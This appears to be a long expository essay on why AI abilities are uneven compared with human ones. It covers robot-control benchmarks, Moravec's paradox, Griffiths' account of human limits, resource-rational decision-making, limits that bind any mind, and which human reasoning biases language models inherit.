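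The idea that tasks easy for people tend to be hard for machines may partly reflect which tasks people notice. Sorting a list of names is easy for both people and computers, and predicting the weather a month ahead is beyond both, but people don't cite these as a paradox. Testing the idea would require a fair sample of tasks, and it isn't clear how to draw one. The evolutionary explanation also has exceptions. Recognizing faces is a very old ability, yet an ordinary phone can do it.

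A simpler explanation for the uneven abilities of today's models is a shortage of data about movement. The internet contains vast amounts of writing about mathematics but very few records of how fingers move when someone folds a shirt. Moravec's account implies that movement will stay difficult until machines have far more computing power. If the problem is a lack of data, movement could quickly become easier once developers collect enough examples.

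### What the robots could do

In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested nine language models on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The firm's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks, most of them household jobs. Each model got five practice attempts at each task, from which it could keep only the notes and programs it wrote. It then had ten scored attempts, each in a new room with a different layout.

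GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes out of 100. It succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All nine models, including Astra, reached the goal in every test of walking around packages. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's successes, so it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the rest. Across all the models, the robots put five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none of them got any laundry into the washing machine.

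This looks like a striking confirmation of Moravec's paradox, especially as the models did well at tasks where the hard part was working out the answer. Walking isn't really an exception, because a controller separate from the language models kept the robot balanced, as Laurente-Ticong explains in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. Anthropic found earlier in 2026 that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, and do much better when they supervise a controller already trained to move.

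Grasping was the main difficulty. Whenever the robot succeeded in moving a box to a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers around it. In an extra experiment, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

However, the comparison with people isn't entirely fair. A person loading a washing machine has a sense of touch and adjusts their grip without thinking, whereas the models wrote programs to control an unfamiliar robot from camera images. Most people would also find that very difficult, and Artificial Analysis doesn't report a human score for it. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment by Robocurve in which GPT-6 Astra or a closely related model controlled real robot arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With better control software and the same model, successes rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten,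 and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Some of the apparent lack of physical skill is therefore due to a poor connection between the model and the robot.

Robot models trained specifically on movement have different strengths from general models. RoboDojo is a set of 42 simulated robot tasks. Some need precise handling, such as putting tubes into a rack, and others need book smarts, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest possible number. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that GPT-6 Astra was excellent at the book-smarts tasks but struggled with precision, while the best specialized robot models were excellent at precision but struggled with the book-smarts tasks. Astra briefly had the highest average score, but it might not have if RoboDojo had included a couple more precision tasks.

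Speed is another problem. According to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Astra has to pause for seconds between movements and is too large to run on board a robot. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement, but Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over, because it reacts too slowly when something changes.

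Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 shows how much training on movement can achieve. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot took metal brackets out of bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car required, succeeding 96% of the time. A 4% failure rate is still high for a factory, since a robot doing the job 500 times a day would fail about 20 times. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining failures to be hard to eliminate. Carolina Parada, the company's head of robotics, said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different tasks.

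Progress has been faster than some roboticists expected. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews the designer of a set of household challenges that robots began to complete within months. He had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence did both using only cameras, by training its model on more demonstrations. To provide these, a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and the model learns to copy the movements.

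This supports the explanation based on data. Moravec's paradox still fairly describes what general models do well and badly, but it is a poor guide to how long their physical weaknesses will last. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 46.1 out of 100 on the humanoid test, including credit for partly finished tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored 71.0.

### Whether the unevenness will last

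Morris and colleagues expect AI's jaggedness to last. One reason is the training pressure Karpathy describes, since developers reward some abilities much more than others. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on checkable tasks may increase jaggedness by pushing a model towards particular goals, while broader training data might reduce it. They also cite older work showing that the usual way of training neural networks leaves blind spots that people would not predict.

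Another, more basic reason is that the index measures a model against the human profile, so a model counts as smooth only if it is strong and weak in the same areas as humans. A system with different hardware and a different history would match that profile only by coincidence, or because someone worked to make it match.

Morris and colleagues also describe the opposite view, that jaggedness is temporary because a sufficiently advanced AI could direct its own learning and remove its remaining weaknesses. Recent history gives this view some support. General models went from very weak to strong at unfamiliar puzzles in little more than a year, and they may have improved similarly at long research tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a comparison published in 2025 in which people scored twice as high as AI agents when both had 32 hours. In TasteVal, the best model of late 2026 used computing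 time more efficiently than the best human experts. The two tests are different, so this is only rough evidence of a reversal.

In these cases, though, human developers did much of the repair. To repair itself, a model would have to notice a weakness, find or create suitable practice, tell whether it was improving, and learn without losing other abilities. Current models can do parts of this. Infobae reports that DeepMind used its general model Gemini 4 Argon to turn one real scene into thousands of simulations for training robots, and to help investigate why robots failed. A model that can write its own practice material could fill many gaps that exist only because human data is scarce.

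Noticing the weakness may be the hardest step. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that human experts usually recognize where their competence ends, and that current models do not. KataGo, for example, rated its chance of winning as almost certain while its opponent surrounded its stones. Even the developers may not be able to help much. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) points out that researchers rarely know which intermediate results a large model needs for a task, or whether it computes them, so a gap is much easier to observe than to explain. Success at some tasks is also not easy to test. A model can practice stacking simulated dishes all night, but it can't so easily check whether it has understood what a customer wanted.

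The two views disagree less than they seem to, because one is mainly about gaps and the other is about unevenness in general. Developers, or the models themselves, might eventually raise every ability above the human level while some remained far higher than others. This would be likely if only because the room for improvement above the human level varies so much from task to task. Abilities would then remain permanently uneven even after the embarrassing failures had ended.

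It is easier to check how close general models are to overcoming their embarrassing failures than to tell whether they ever will. Test designers can keep looking for simple tasks that nearly everyone can do and the best models cannot. In mid-2026, they could still find enough of these tasks to fill an exam, using little more than shapes and loops.

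## Human limits that a machine could escape, and limits that bind any mind

The first AI to at least match people at every mental skill will probably be much better than people at many of them, as AI Impacts pointed out. An example with invented numbers shows how large its lead could be.

Suppose an AI has three abilities, at 10%, 40% and 200% of the human level, and each doubles every year. The weakest must grow tenfold to reach the human level, which takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 years. By then the other two have also grown tenfold, to 4 and 20 times the human level. So when this AI first matches people at its weakest ability, it is already better than they are at the other two.

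The size of its lead depends on how the abilities grow. The table shows the abilities under some other invented assumptions, as multiples of the human level, when the weakest reaches that level.

| How the abilities grow | Years needed | Middle ability | Strongest ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All double every year | 3.3 | 4 | 20 |
| All gain 20 percentage points a year | 4.5 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| The weakest doubles every six months, the others every year | 1.7 | 1.3 | 6.3 |
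| All double every year, but the middle one cannot exceed 1.05 | 3.3 | 1.05 | 20 |

AI abilities may grow steadily rather than by doubling. *The shape of AGI*, a blog essay from the time of GPT-4, argues that capabilities grow roughly with the logarithm of computing power. If so, each doubling of computing power adds a similar amount to an ability. The essay estimates that GPT-4 took about 100 times as much computation to train as GPT-3.5 and compares the improvement to the difference between a high-school student and a college student.

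A reader of the essay objected that larger models also gain new ways to use their abilities, such as reasoning step by step. In 2021, researchers estimated that without better methods, a model like GPT-3 would need 10^35 parameters to score 40% on a set of mathematics problems. Two years later, GPT-4 scored 73% using a tool that ran code. Smooth curves can be a poor guide to how quickly a particular ability will grow, so we can't say much in advance about how large an AI's lead would be.

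An AI also can't do much better than people at tasks they already do almost perfectly, such as recognizing everyday objects. Developers may concentrate on improving an AI's worst abilities, which would narrow its lead over people at the others. And abilities learned by imitating people might all level off near the human level.

The toy case also assumes that we can measure every ability on a common scale with a meaningful zero. One person can know twice as many words as another, but it makes little sense to call someone twice as good at chess. A player rated 2,800 has twice the rating of one rated 1,400, but adding 1,000 points to every rating would reduce the ratio to about 1.6 without changing who beats whom. The basic argument, though, depends only on whether each ability is above or below the human level. Many different abilities are unlikely to cross that level together, and those that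 cross early have time to improve further.

The most questionable assumption is that an AGI must match people at *every* ability. If matching them at two of the three were enough, the AI in the toy case would qualify after only 1.3 years, with its abilities at 25%, 100% and 500% of the human level. It would be far better than people at one ability and far worse at another. Genewein and colleagues use a definition of this kind and also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks.

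AI Impacts considered calling a machine human-level if it was "competitive with a human", with some superhuman talents and some missing skills, but found this hard to define. A company may pay more for a microscope than for an employee, but that doesn't make the microscope an AGI. AI Impacts warned that many predictions about human-level AI could come true before any machine technically qualified. This seems right, because a machine can often make up for a missing skill. The first chess computers to beat grandmasters probably judged positions less well than their opponents, but could search far more moves. Similarly, an AI might transform scientific research while being worse than most people at recognizing faces.

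### Time to learn

The parity argument gives no reason to expect machines to be ahead at one thing rather than another. The psychologist Thomas Griffiths offers a partial explanation in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). He traces much of what is distinctive about human thought to three limits: people have little time to learn, a brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy the contents of one brain into another. He thinks these limits account for some of our best abilities as well as our weaknesses, so a machine that escaped them might have neither.

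People have to learn everything they know from less than a million hours of experience, and they often learn from much less. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would not have survived long enough to learn. Machines can learn from as much data as their developers can collect or afford. Griffiths calculated that the training text for GPT-3, a 2020 language model, would take more than 5,000 years to read aloud.

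This also means that a machine has less need to learn quickly. People can learn from a few examples because they have strong inductive biases, meaning the influences on a learner's conclusions other than the data. Evolution supplied many of these biases, drawing on the experience of far more creatures than any person could observe. Griffiths suggests that training a large model solves in one step a problem that evolution and individual learning solve together in people. It is therefore a little unfair to compare the trillions of words used to train a language model with the words a child hears.

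Developers can also train a system to learn quickly, using methods known as metalearning. One popular method looks for a starting point θ from which a network can learn any of several tasks in a single step. It minimizes

sum over t of L_t(θ − α∇L_t(θ)),

where L_t is the error on task t, ∇L_t(θ) is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose θ is a single number, one task is to reach 2 and another is to reach 6. The error is the squared distance from the target, and each step covers half that distance. A learner that starts at 4 gets to 3 on one task and 5 on the other, for a total error of 1 + 1 = 2. A learner that starts at 0 gets to 1 and 3, for a total of 1 + 9 = 10. The number 4 solves neither task, but it is a good place from which to learn both. Griffiths compares the search for θ to evolution, and the single step to what an individual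 learns in a lifetime.

A machine will need to learn from a few examples wherever data is scarce, as in cosmology, or wherever users expect it to adapt to them quickly. It may never become as good at this as people are if its developers can always buy more examples.

### Computing power and memory

People can't add more brain when a problem gets harder, and Griffiths thinks this is why they divide problems into parts. His example is the Rubik's cube. Any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the fastest human solvers use about 50. They complete one stage at a time, using a few dozen to a few hundred memorized sequences, and the method fits into a short booklet. Griffiths describes the shortest solutions as a gigantic lookup table with little structure. A mind with enough computing power could plan directly to the end without intermediate goals. This may explain why experts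 sometimes find a Go program's moves alien, since a move can slightly improve the program's chances much later in the game without achieving anything a person would recognize as a goal.

However, computers also use shortcuts to solve the cube. A lookup table with one byte for each of its roughly 4.3 × 10^19 positions would fill 43 million one-terabyte drives, so practical programs combine much smaller tables with a search. Their shortcuts differ from people's because computers can search faster and remember more.

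Genewein and colleagues say that digital systems have advantages that grow as computers improve, including speed and memory. Current models can already take in several books within seconds. With more computing power, developers can speed up a single line of reasoning or run many lines at once. Unlike human thought, this computation should also keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computation for a given task gets at least four times cheaper each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $1,000 in ten years.

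More hardware will not necessarily relax every limit on memory. Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), distinguishes a computer's memory from working memory, the information a mind can actively use at one time. If a computer simulated a human brain, extra memory chips would not let the simulated person keep a longer telephone number in mind. Differences in people's working memory may come from how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information, which depends more on how the brain is organized than on its size. Consistent with this, GPT-5 scored low on working memory even though it ran on computers with enormous memories.

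### Copying and communication

A trained surgeon can't copy her skill into a student. She has to demonstrate, explain and correct, and repeat this for each new student. Griffiths thinks language and teaching exist largely because people have no faster way to share what they know. These methods have let people accumulate far more knowledge than one brain could hold. No scientist has seen all the experiments in a field, but each can begin with theories that fit earlier evidence well. Comparing an AI with a single unaided person therefore leaves out much of what human intelligence has achieved.

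Digital systems can skip most of this work. Genewein and colleagues point out that developers can copy a system exactly, including everything it has learned, and move it to a better computer. They can pause copies, restore them from a backup, or start thousands more. Copies can also directly share their experiences, or even the adjustments that training makes to their networks. Griffiths observes that being destroyed might be less of a loss for an intelligent system that could pass on its experience to another copy.

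However, shared experience is not always enough to learn from. Genewein and colleagues note that watching someone else's decisions may not reveal what caused them. If an AI sees which drug a doctor prescribes but not what the patient told her, it could easily learn the wrong rule. Copies also have the same blind spots, so a thousand copies of KataGo would be no better than one at defending a ring-shaped group. Human teams benefit from having members with different skills, and it is still unclear how much a team of nearly identical AIs can benefit in this way.

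Fast communication might also remove a reason to think in abstractions. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who compares how much information a mind can process with how fast it can take information in or send it out. People process a great deal but communicate slowly, so they need a good internal model of storms to describe one in a sentence, or a good model of a friend to understand what that friend means by a raised eyebrow. Lawrence argues that a machine that can exchange huge amounts of raw data may not need such models, and so may never form them or may form very different ones.

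This is plausible, but slow communication is not the only pressure towards abstraction. A network with a limited number of parameters can't memorize all its training data, so it also benefits from learning general rules. Genewein and colleagues add that models trained on human data do seem to understand human abstractions, though they are unsure whether this fully solves the problem.

Genewein and colleagues are more concerned about an "abstraction barrier". Their co-author Alexander Lerchner hypothesizes that models trained mainly on human writing may only recombine concepts that people already have. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could reason its way to general relativity. The AI proofs of 2026 count against a strong version of this hypothesis, since at least one of them used a completely new construction. But a mathematician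 can build a new construction entirely from existing definitions, whereas physicists had to observe the world to develop concepts such as force. The proofs don't show that a language model could have developed such concepts.

If Griffiths is right, a machine should resemble people more closely when it faces all the human limits at once. He gives the example of a space probe that has to do many kinds of tasks with little power, make its own decisions in time, and communicate with Earth over a slow link. Most AI systems run in large data centers and don't face such limits.

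### Why any finite mind takes shortcuts

Even a data center has limited computing power. In classical decision theory, a rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The theory doesn't account for the computation needed to find that action. If 300 yes-or-no facts might affect a decision, there are about 10^90 combinations to consider, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) calls the classical theory an unrealistic ideal for any intelligent system with finite computing resources.

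Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose a more realistic standard, which includes the cost of thinking. Among all the methods of deciding that a particular brain can carry out, the best method h is the one that maximizes

E[u(result)] − E[cost of using h].

Here E means the expected value, and u(result) measures how good the outcome is. The cost includes the time and attention the thinker could have spent on something else. The standard comes from AI research, where a program is "bounded-optimal" if no program that could run on the same machine would do better.

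Suppose a right answer earns 100 points and a wrong one earns none. Suppose also that a person and a machine can use the same three methods, but the machine needs only a tenth of the resources to do the same thinking.

| Method | Chance of being right | Net value for the person | Net value for the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Think briefly | 80% | 80 − 10 = 70 | 80 − 1 = 79 |
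| Think at length | 90% | 90 − 40 = 50 | 90 − 4 = 86 |

The person should think briefly and accept being wrong one time in five, while the machine should think at length and will be wrong half as often. If the right answer were worth only 10 points, the person should guess and the machine should think briefly. When thinking takes fewer resources, errors become rarer, but the machine should still stop at some point.

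Lieder and Griffiths use this standard to explain several human habits that psychologists have often treated as mistakes. People tend to take the first option that is good enough. Someone who wants to win at least $5 may choose the second of seven gambles because all its prizes are above $5.50, without looking at the other five. People also ignore most of the factors that might affect a decision, and one analysis found that it is often best to consider only the one to three most relevant. In a habit called anchoring, people's numerical estimates tend to stay too close to their first guess. This could be reasonable if each further adjustment takes time and improves the estimate only a little.

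In another example, someone repeatedly chooses between option A, which pays out 70% of the time, and option B, which pays out whenever A doesn't. Always choosing A would win 70% of the time. People often choose A only about 70% of the time, which lowers their success rate to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. They would behave this way if they imagined one possible outcome before each choice and picked the option that won in it. Imagining three outcomes and going with the majority would raise their success rate to 61%. But if imagining an outcome takes as long as acting, each choice would take four units of time instead of two, and they would win barely half as often per hour. Imagining more outcomes is worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences, and experiments have found that people choose the better option more often when more money is at stake.

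These explanations show that a habit could be a good use of limited resources, but not that people are close to the best possible use. In one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between quality and time, but their behavior agreed with the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time. Lieder and Griffiths concede that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that they sometimes move from using the idea as a research method to claiming that it describes people. The concern is serious because a researcher who is free to choose how much time and effort count against a strategy can make many mistakes look sensible.

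However, the case for shortcuts in machines depends only on machines having finite resources, whether or not people are resource-rational. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes resource-rational analysis as a way to model both human and artificial cognition. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) draws on it to study reasoning by language models, which also need some way to choose what to compute and when to stop. AlphaZero's search already has a form of selective attention, and it may barely examine a strong move that its network underrates.

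A general AI could therefore settle for a good enough answer, ignore a factor that turns out to matter, or stay too close to its first guess. Even an AI that had never learned from people could make these humanlike errors, and language models can also copy biases from human writing. But an AI would probably make errors on different tasks than people do, because the effort a task takes is different for a computer. Remembering a telephone number takes a computer almost no effort, so there is no similar reason to expect an AI to forget one.

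### How much better than an expert

Sotala tries to estimate how far an AI could improve on human expertise, starting with how people become experts. In an example from the psychologist Gary Klein, a firefighter lieutenant was fighting a kitchen fire when something seemed wrong. The room was too hot and too quiet, and water hardly affected the flames. He ordered his crew out, and the floor collapsed as soon as they had left, because the main fire was in a basement he didn't know about. The lieutenant at first thought extrasensory perception had warned him. Sotala's explanation is that the lieutenant's brain had automatically compared the fire with others he had seen.

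People can develop intuition like this only if their field has stable patterns and gives them clear feedback. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants generally perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists generally perform badly. In some fields, experienced people do hardly better than novices. An AI would have the same difficulty in a job where it never found out whether it was right.

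But how predictable a field is depends partly on who is trying to predict it. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories. Sotala thinks individual people's behavior could similarly become much more predictable to an AI that noticed patterns we miss.

His best evidence that people are not close to the limit comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest in forecasting political and economic events. Organizers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

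(p − x)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − x))²,

where p is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5. In the first year, the best participants, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. These scores are equivalent to giving the actual outcome a probability of about 65% and 57% every time. The superforecasters scored 0.07 at the end of the second year, equivalent to about 81%, although different questions may explain some of the change. They also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead.

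Sotala attributes much of their success to considering many possible causes. According to Klein, people can usually imagine only about three causes interacting over about six steps. One professor predicted Poland's change to a market economy fairly well using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. His main mistake was expecting the government to close unproductive factories as ruthlessly as it had promised. An AI could add the government's caution to its model and run it again, while other copies investigated other causes. Computer models with tens of thousands of variables already exist, but combining knowledge from many fields in one model is much harder.

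The superforecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors than other participants did, so Sotala thinks even moderately larger simulations could make an AI far more capable. This doesn't quite follow, because the superforecasters may have differed from the others in many ways, and we can't tell how much of their advantage came from considering more factors.

Sotala's argument about learning speed is stronger. The size of the birth canal and the energy that neurons use limit the human brain for reasons unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be. It would be a strange coincidence if the benefits ran out at exactly the level our biology allows. He also cites a long-term study of talented young people in the United States. Among those in the top 1% of ability, 3% of the highest quarter later held tenured posts at top-50 universities, compared with 0.4% of the lowest quarter. This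 suggests that extra ability is still useful near the top of the human range, though tenure also depends on competition for scarce posts.

### Limits on every mind

Some limits apply to any mind. Genewein and colleagues list several, but they warn that we can rarely use these limits to work out whether a particular achievement is possible. For example, none of them settles whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

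The laws of physics limit how fast any mind can think and how much it can store. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. At that limit, a computer using 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, could erase no more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Signals also can't travel faster than light, so a message takes at least 67 milliseconds to get halfway round the Earth. A mind spread across the planet would have to wait that long for its most distant parts, while an ordinary processor completes about 200 million cycles in the same time. But nerve signals are millions of times slower than light, so machines could far exceed the human level before reaching these physical limits.

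The pace of experiments is likely to matter much sooner. Bacteria grow and metals corrode at their own speed, and Genewein and colleagues note that researchers can't yet simulate such complicated processes precisely enough to avoid waiting for them. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a research project and an AI thinks s times faster than people, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

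If a project is 60% thinking and 40% waiting, an AI that thinks 100 times faster would speed it up by a factor of only about 2.5, which is also the limit for infinitely fast thinking. An AI could do better by running experiments in parallel, or by choosing them well enough to need fewer, as the best model in TasteVal did. But some experiments have to be done in sequence, and building the equipment also takes time.

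A mind may also lack the information it needs. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and nobody can measure how each toss begins, the best strategy is to predict heads every time, which will be wrong 40% of the time. Historical questions can be even harder to answer. Sotala repeats an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who asked how the 20th century would have gone if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The century would surely have been very different, but no amount of intelligence could work out the details. People can predict political events up to about a year ahead with reasonable accuracy, but they do little better than chance at three to five years. An AI might see somewhat further, but small unmeasured causes will eventually make its predictions unreliable too.

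Other problems remain hard even with complete information. A driver who wants the shortest round trip through 20 places has about 6 × 10^16 possible routes, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need almost two years to check them all. One more place would make it nearly 39 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only two more places in the same two years. Better methods help far more than speed, and programs have found the shortest routes through tens of thousands of points by ruling out most possibilities without checking them. But most computer scientists believe that no method can find the shortest route quickly in every case, though nobody has proved it. Genewein and colleagues point out that such limits usually concern the worst case and an approximate answer is often good enough. An AI would therefore plan most delivery routes very well but occasionally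 miss the best one.

Finally, no computer can solve certain problems in general, even with unlimited time. The best-known is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could always determine this. We could then write another program, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the answer is yes, D runs forever, and if it is no, D stops. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is impossible, so H can't exist. Kurt Gödel proved a related result. If a computer can list a consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms.

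The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that human consciousness may depend on physics that no computer can simulate. If he is right, people might escape these limits, but most researchers assume that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process, including a brain. In any case, the halting problem rarely prevents programmers from telling whether a particular program will stop, and it should be an obstacle for an AI even less often.

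## Human weaknesses that an AI could learn or be given

An AI can have human weaknesses that its hardware does not impose. It might learn them from human writing, inherit them from a human brain copied into software, or get them from developers who want it to be less capable. Learning from writing matters most at present because language models spend most of their training imitating text that people wrote.

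### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Suppose someone argues that all students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. Someone else argues that all students read, and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. Both arguments have the same invalid form, because the readers who write essays or are professors might not include any students. But people accept the argument about essays much more often, because its conclusion is easier to believe. In one classic experiment, people accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusions were believable. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the argument's content affects a judgment that should depend only on its form.

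In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3.5 and several other models of the time for the same effect. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorized the answers, and gave the same problems to 985 people. On simple questions, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models both did well and the content made little difference. On arguments like those about students, both were strongly biased towards calling an argument valid if its conclusion was believable.

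The hardest problems were versions of the Wason selection task. A player sees four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, since only those cards could break the rule, but most people pick D and 3. People do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards represent a beer drinker, a soda drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. The models also did better with realistic rules than arbitrary ones, though they were generally more accurate than the people.

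The similarity extended to individual questions. Models tended to fail on the same arguments as people, and they were less confident about the ones that people answered slowly. However, their errors on the Wason task differed somewhat. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions. Models made this mistake less often, but they were more likely than people to choose a card like F, to which the rule doesn't apply.

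Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models may have copied human errors from their training text. They also suggest that people and models may have separately learned to trust believable conclusions, a useful shortcut when most statements they encounter are true and believable conclusions are usually correct. Developers of AGI could avoid copied errors by training it on something other than human writing, but any system that learned from mostly true statements might still develop the shortcut by itself.

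Newer models show much less of this effect when they reason in writing before they answer. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) tested ten models on 1,280 arguments. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-32B, a freely downloadable model, judged the arguments correctly.

| Argument | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
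| Valid, believable conclusion | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 98.0% | 100.0% |

They measure the content effect by averaging two gaps in accuracy, one for valid arguments and one for invalid arguments. For immediate answers this gives

½ × [(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] ≈ 35 percentage points,

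or 0.35 on a scale where 1 means that believability decides everything. Reasoning reduced it to about 0.1. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to reason at length, it fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a likely cause inside the models. They compared a model's internal activity when it judged arguments valid with its activity when it judged them invalid, and did the same for statements it judged true and false. The two differences were quite similar. When they added the "true" pattern to the model's activity during a logic problem, its verdict often changed to "valid". So the model had partly confused validity with truth, which logicians treat as separate concepts.

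Developers can remove this weakness if they try. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition that used 960 arguments to score systems on both accuracy and content effect. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score in the competition's main English task by using a language model to help translate each argument into symbols, then looking it up in a table of the 24 valid forms. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arguments that used abstract placeholders instead of real things, and it reached 96% accuracy with little content effect.

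Even models that are much better than people at the Wason task can, without special preparation, share the human pattern of doing better on rules about duties than on arbitrary rules. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki et al., 2026) compared the two kinds of rule, using duties such as a nurse having to wear gloves if there is blood. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved every problem about duties but only 70% of the arbitrary ones. Qwen3-14B solved 97.5% of the problems about duties and 52.5% of the arbitrary ones. Fewer than 10% of people solve the original, arbitrary version.

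### Which biases carry over

Language models may not absorb the whole set of human biases from text. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for six well-known biases in business decisions. Only anchoring clearly went in the human direction, with irrelevant numbers in a question pulling the models' answers towards them. Framing, in which people respond differently to the same option depending on whether it sounds like a gain or a loss, shifted the models' answers in the opposite direction. Escalation of commitment also leaned away from the human pattern, and the other three biases either leaned away or were absent, though each result rests on only five questions.

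Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases in Kraishan's experiment. Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring on all five questions, though the result was just short of statistical significance.

Results can also depend heavily on the test. *DERELAB* (2026) gave models evidence against their earlier conclusions and found significant confirmation bias, the tendency to favor existing beliefs, in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. GPT-5.1 showed a large bias on one type of reasoning and a much smaller one on the other. But on Kraishan's business-decision tasks, the same model leaned away from confirmation bias.

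On another test, people were clearly more biased than models. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) measured how much lower people and models rated comments that contained a logical fallacy. People rated these comments 1.47 points lower when they had no information about the author, but only 0.42 points lower when the comments were labeled as human-written. The label had less effect on GPT-5.2, which rated the comments 0.80 points lower without it and 0.67 points lower with it.

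Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied which stage of training produces the biases. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model imitates text, and fine-tuning then teaches it to follow instructions. They fine-tuned two models with different biases, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on both their own instructions and each other's. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instructions did.

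This suggests that the biases come mainly from pretraining, but it doesn't prove that the models copied them from people. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, which could account for some of the difference. And fine-tuning brought out some biases that had been almost undetectable, raising one measure of T5's tendency to judge arguments by their conclusions from −0.03 to 0.50.

### Errors that people would not make

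Human writing can also give a model weaknesses that people don't have. Language models learn by predicting the next word of text from the internet, so *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted that a model would do better when a task or its answer was common in such text, even if how common they were should make no difference.

One test used a simple cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 places is more than a hundred times as common online as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence encoded with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

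The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on three of the tasks.

| Task | What varied | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | How likely the answer was as a piece of text | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | How likely the answer was as a piece of text | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Which version of the rules applied | 42% | 23% |

GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when asked to multiply it by 7/5 and add 31. It also counted 30 letters correctly but answered 30 when there were 29, and 30 appears more often in text.

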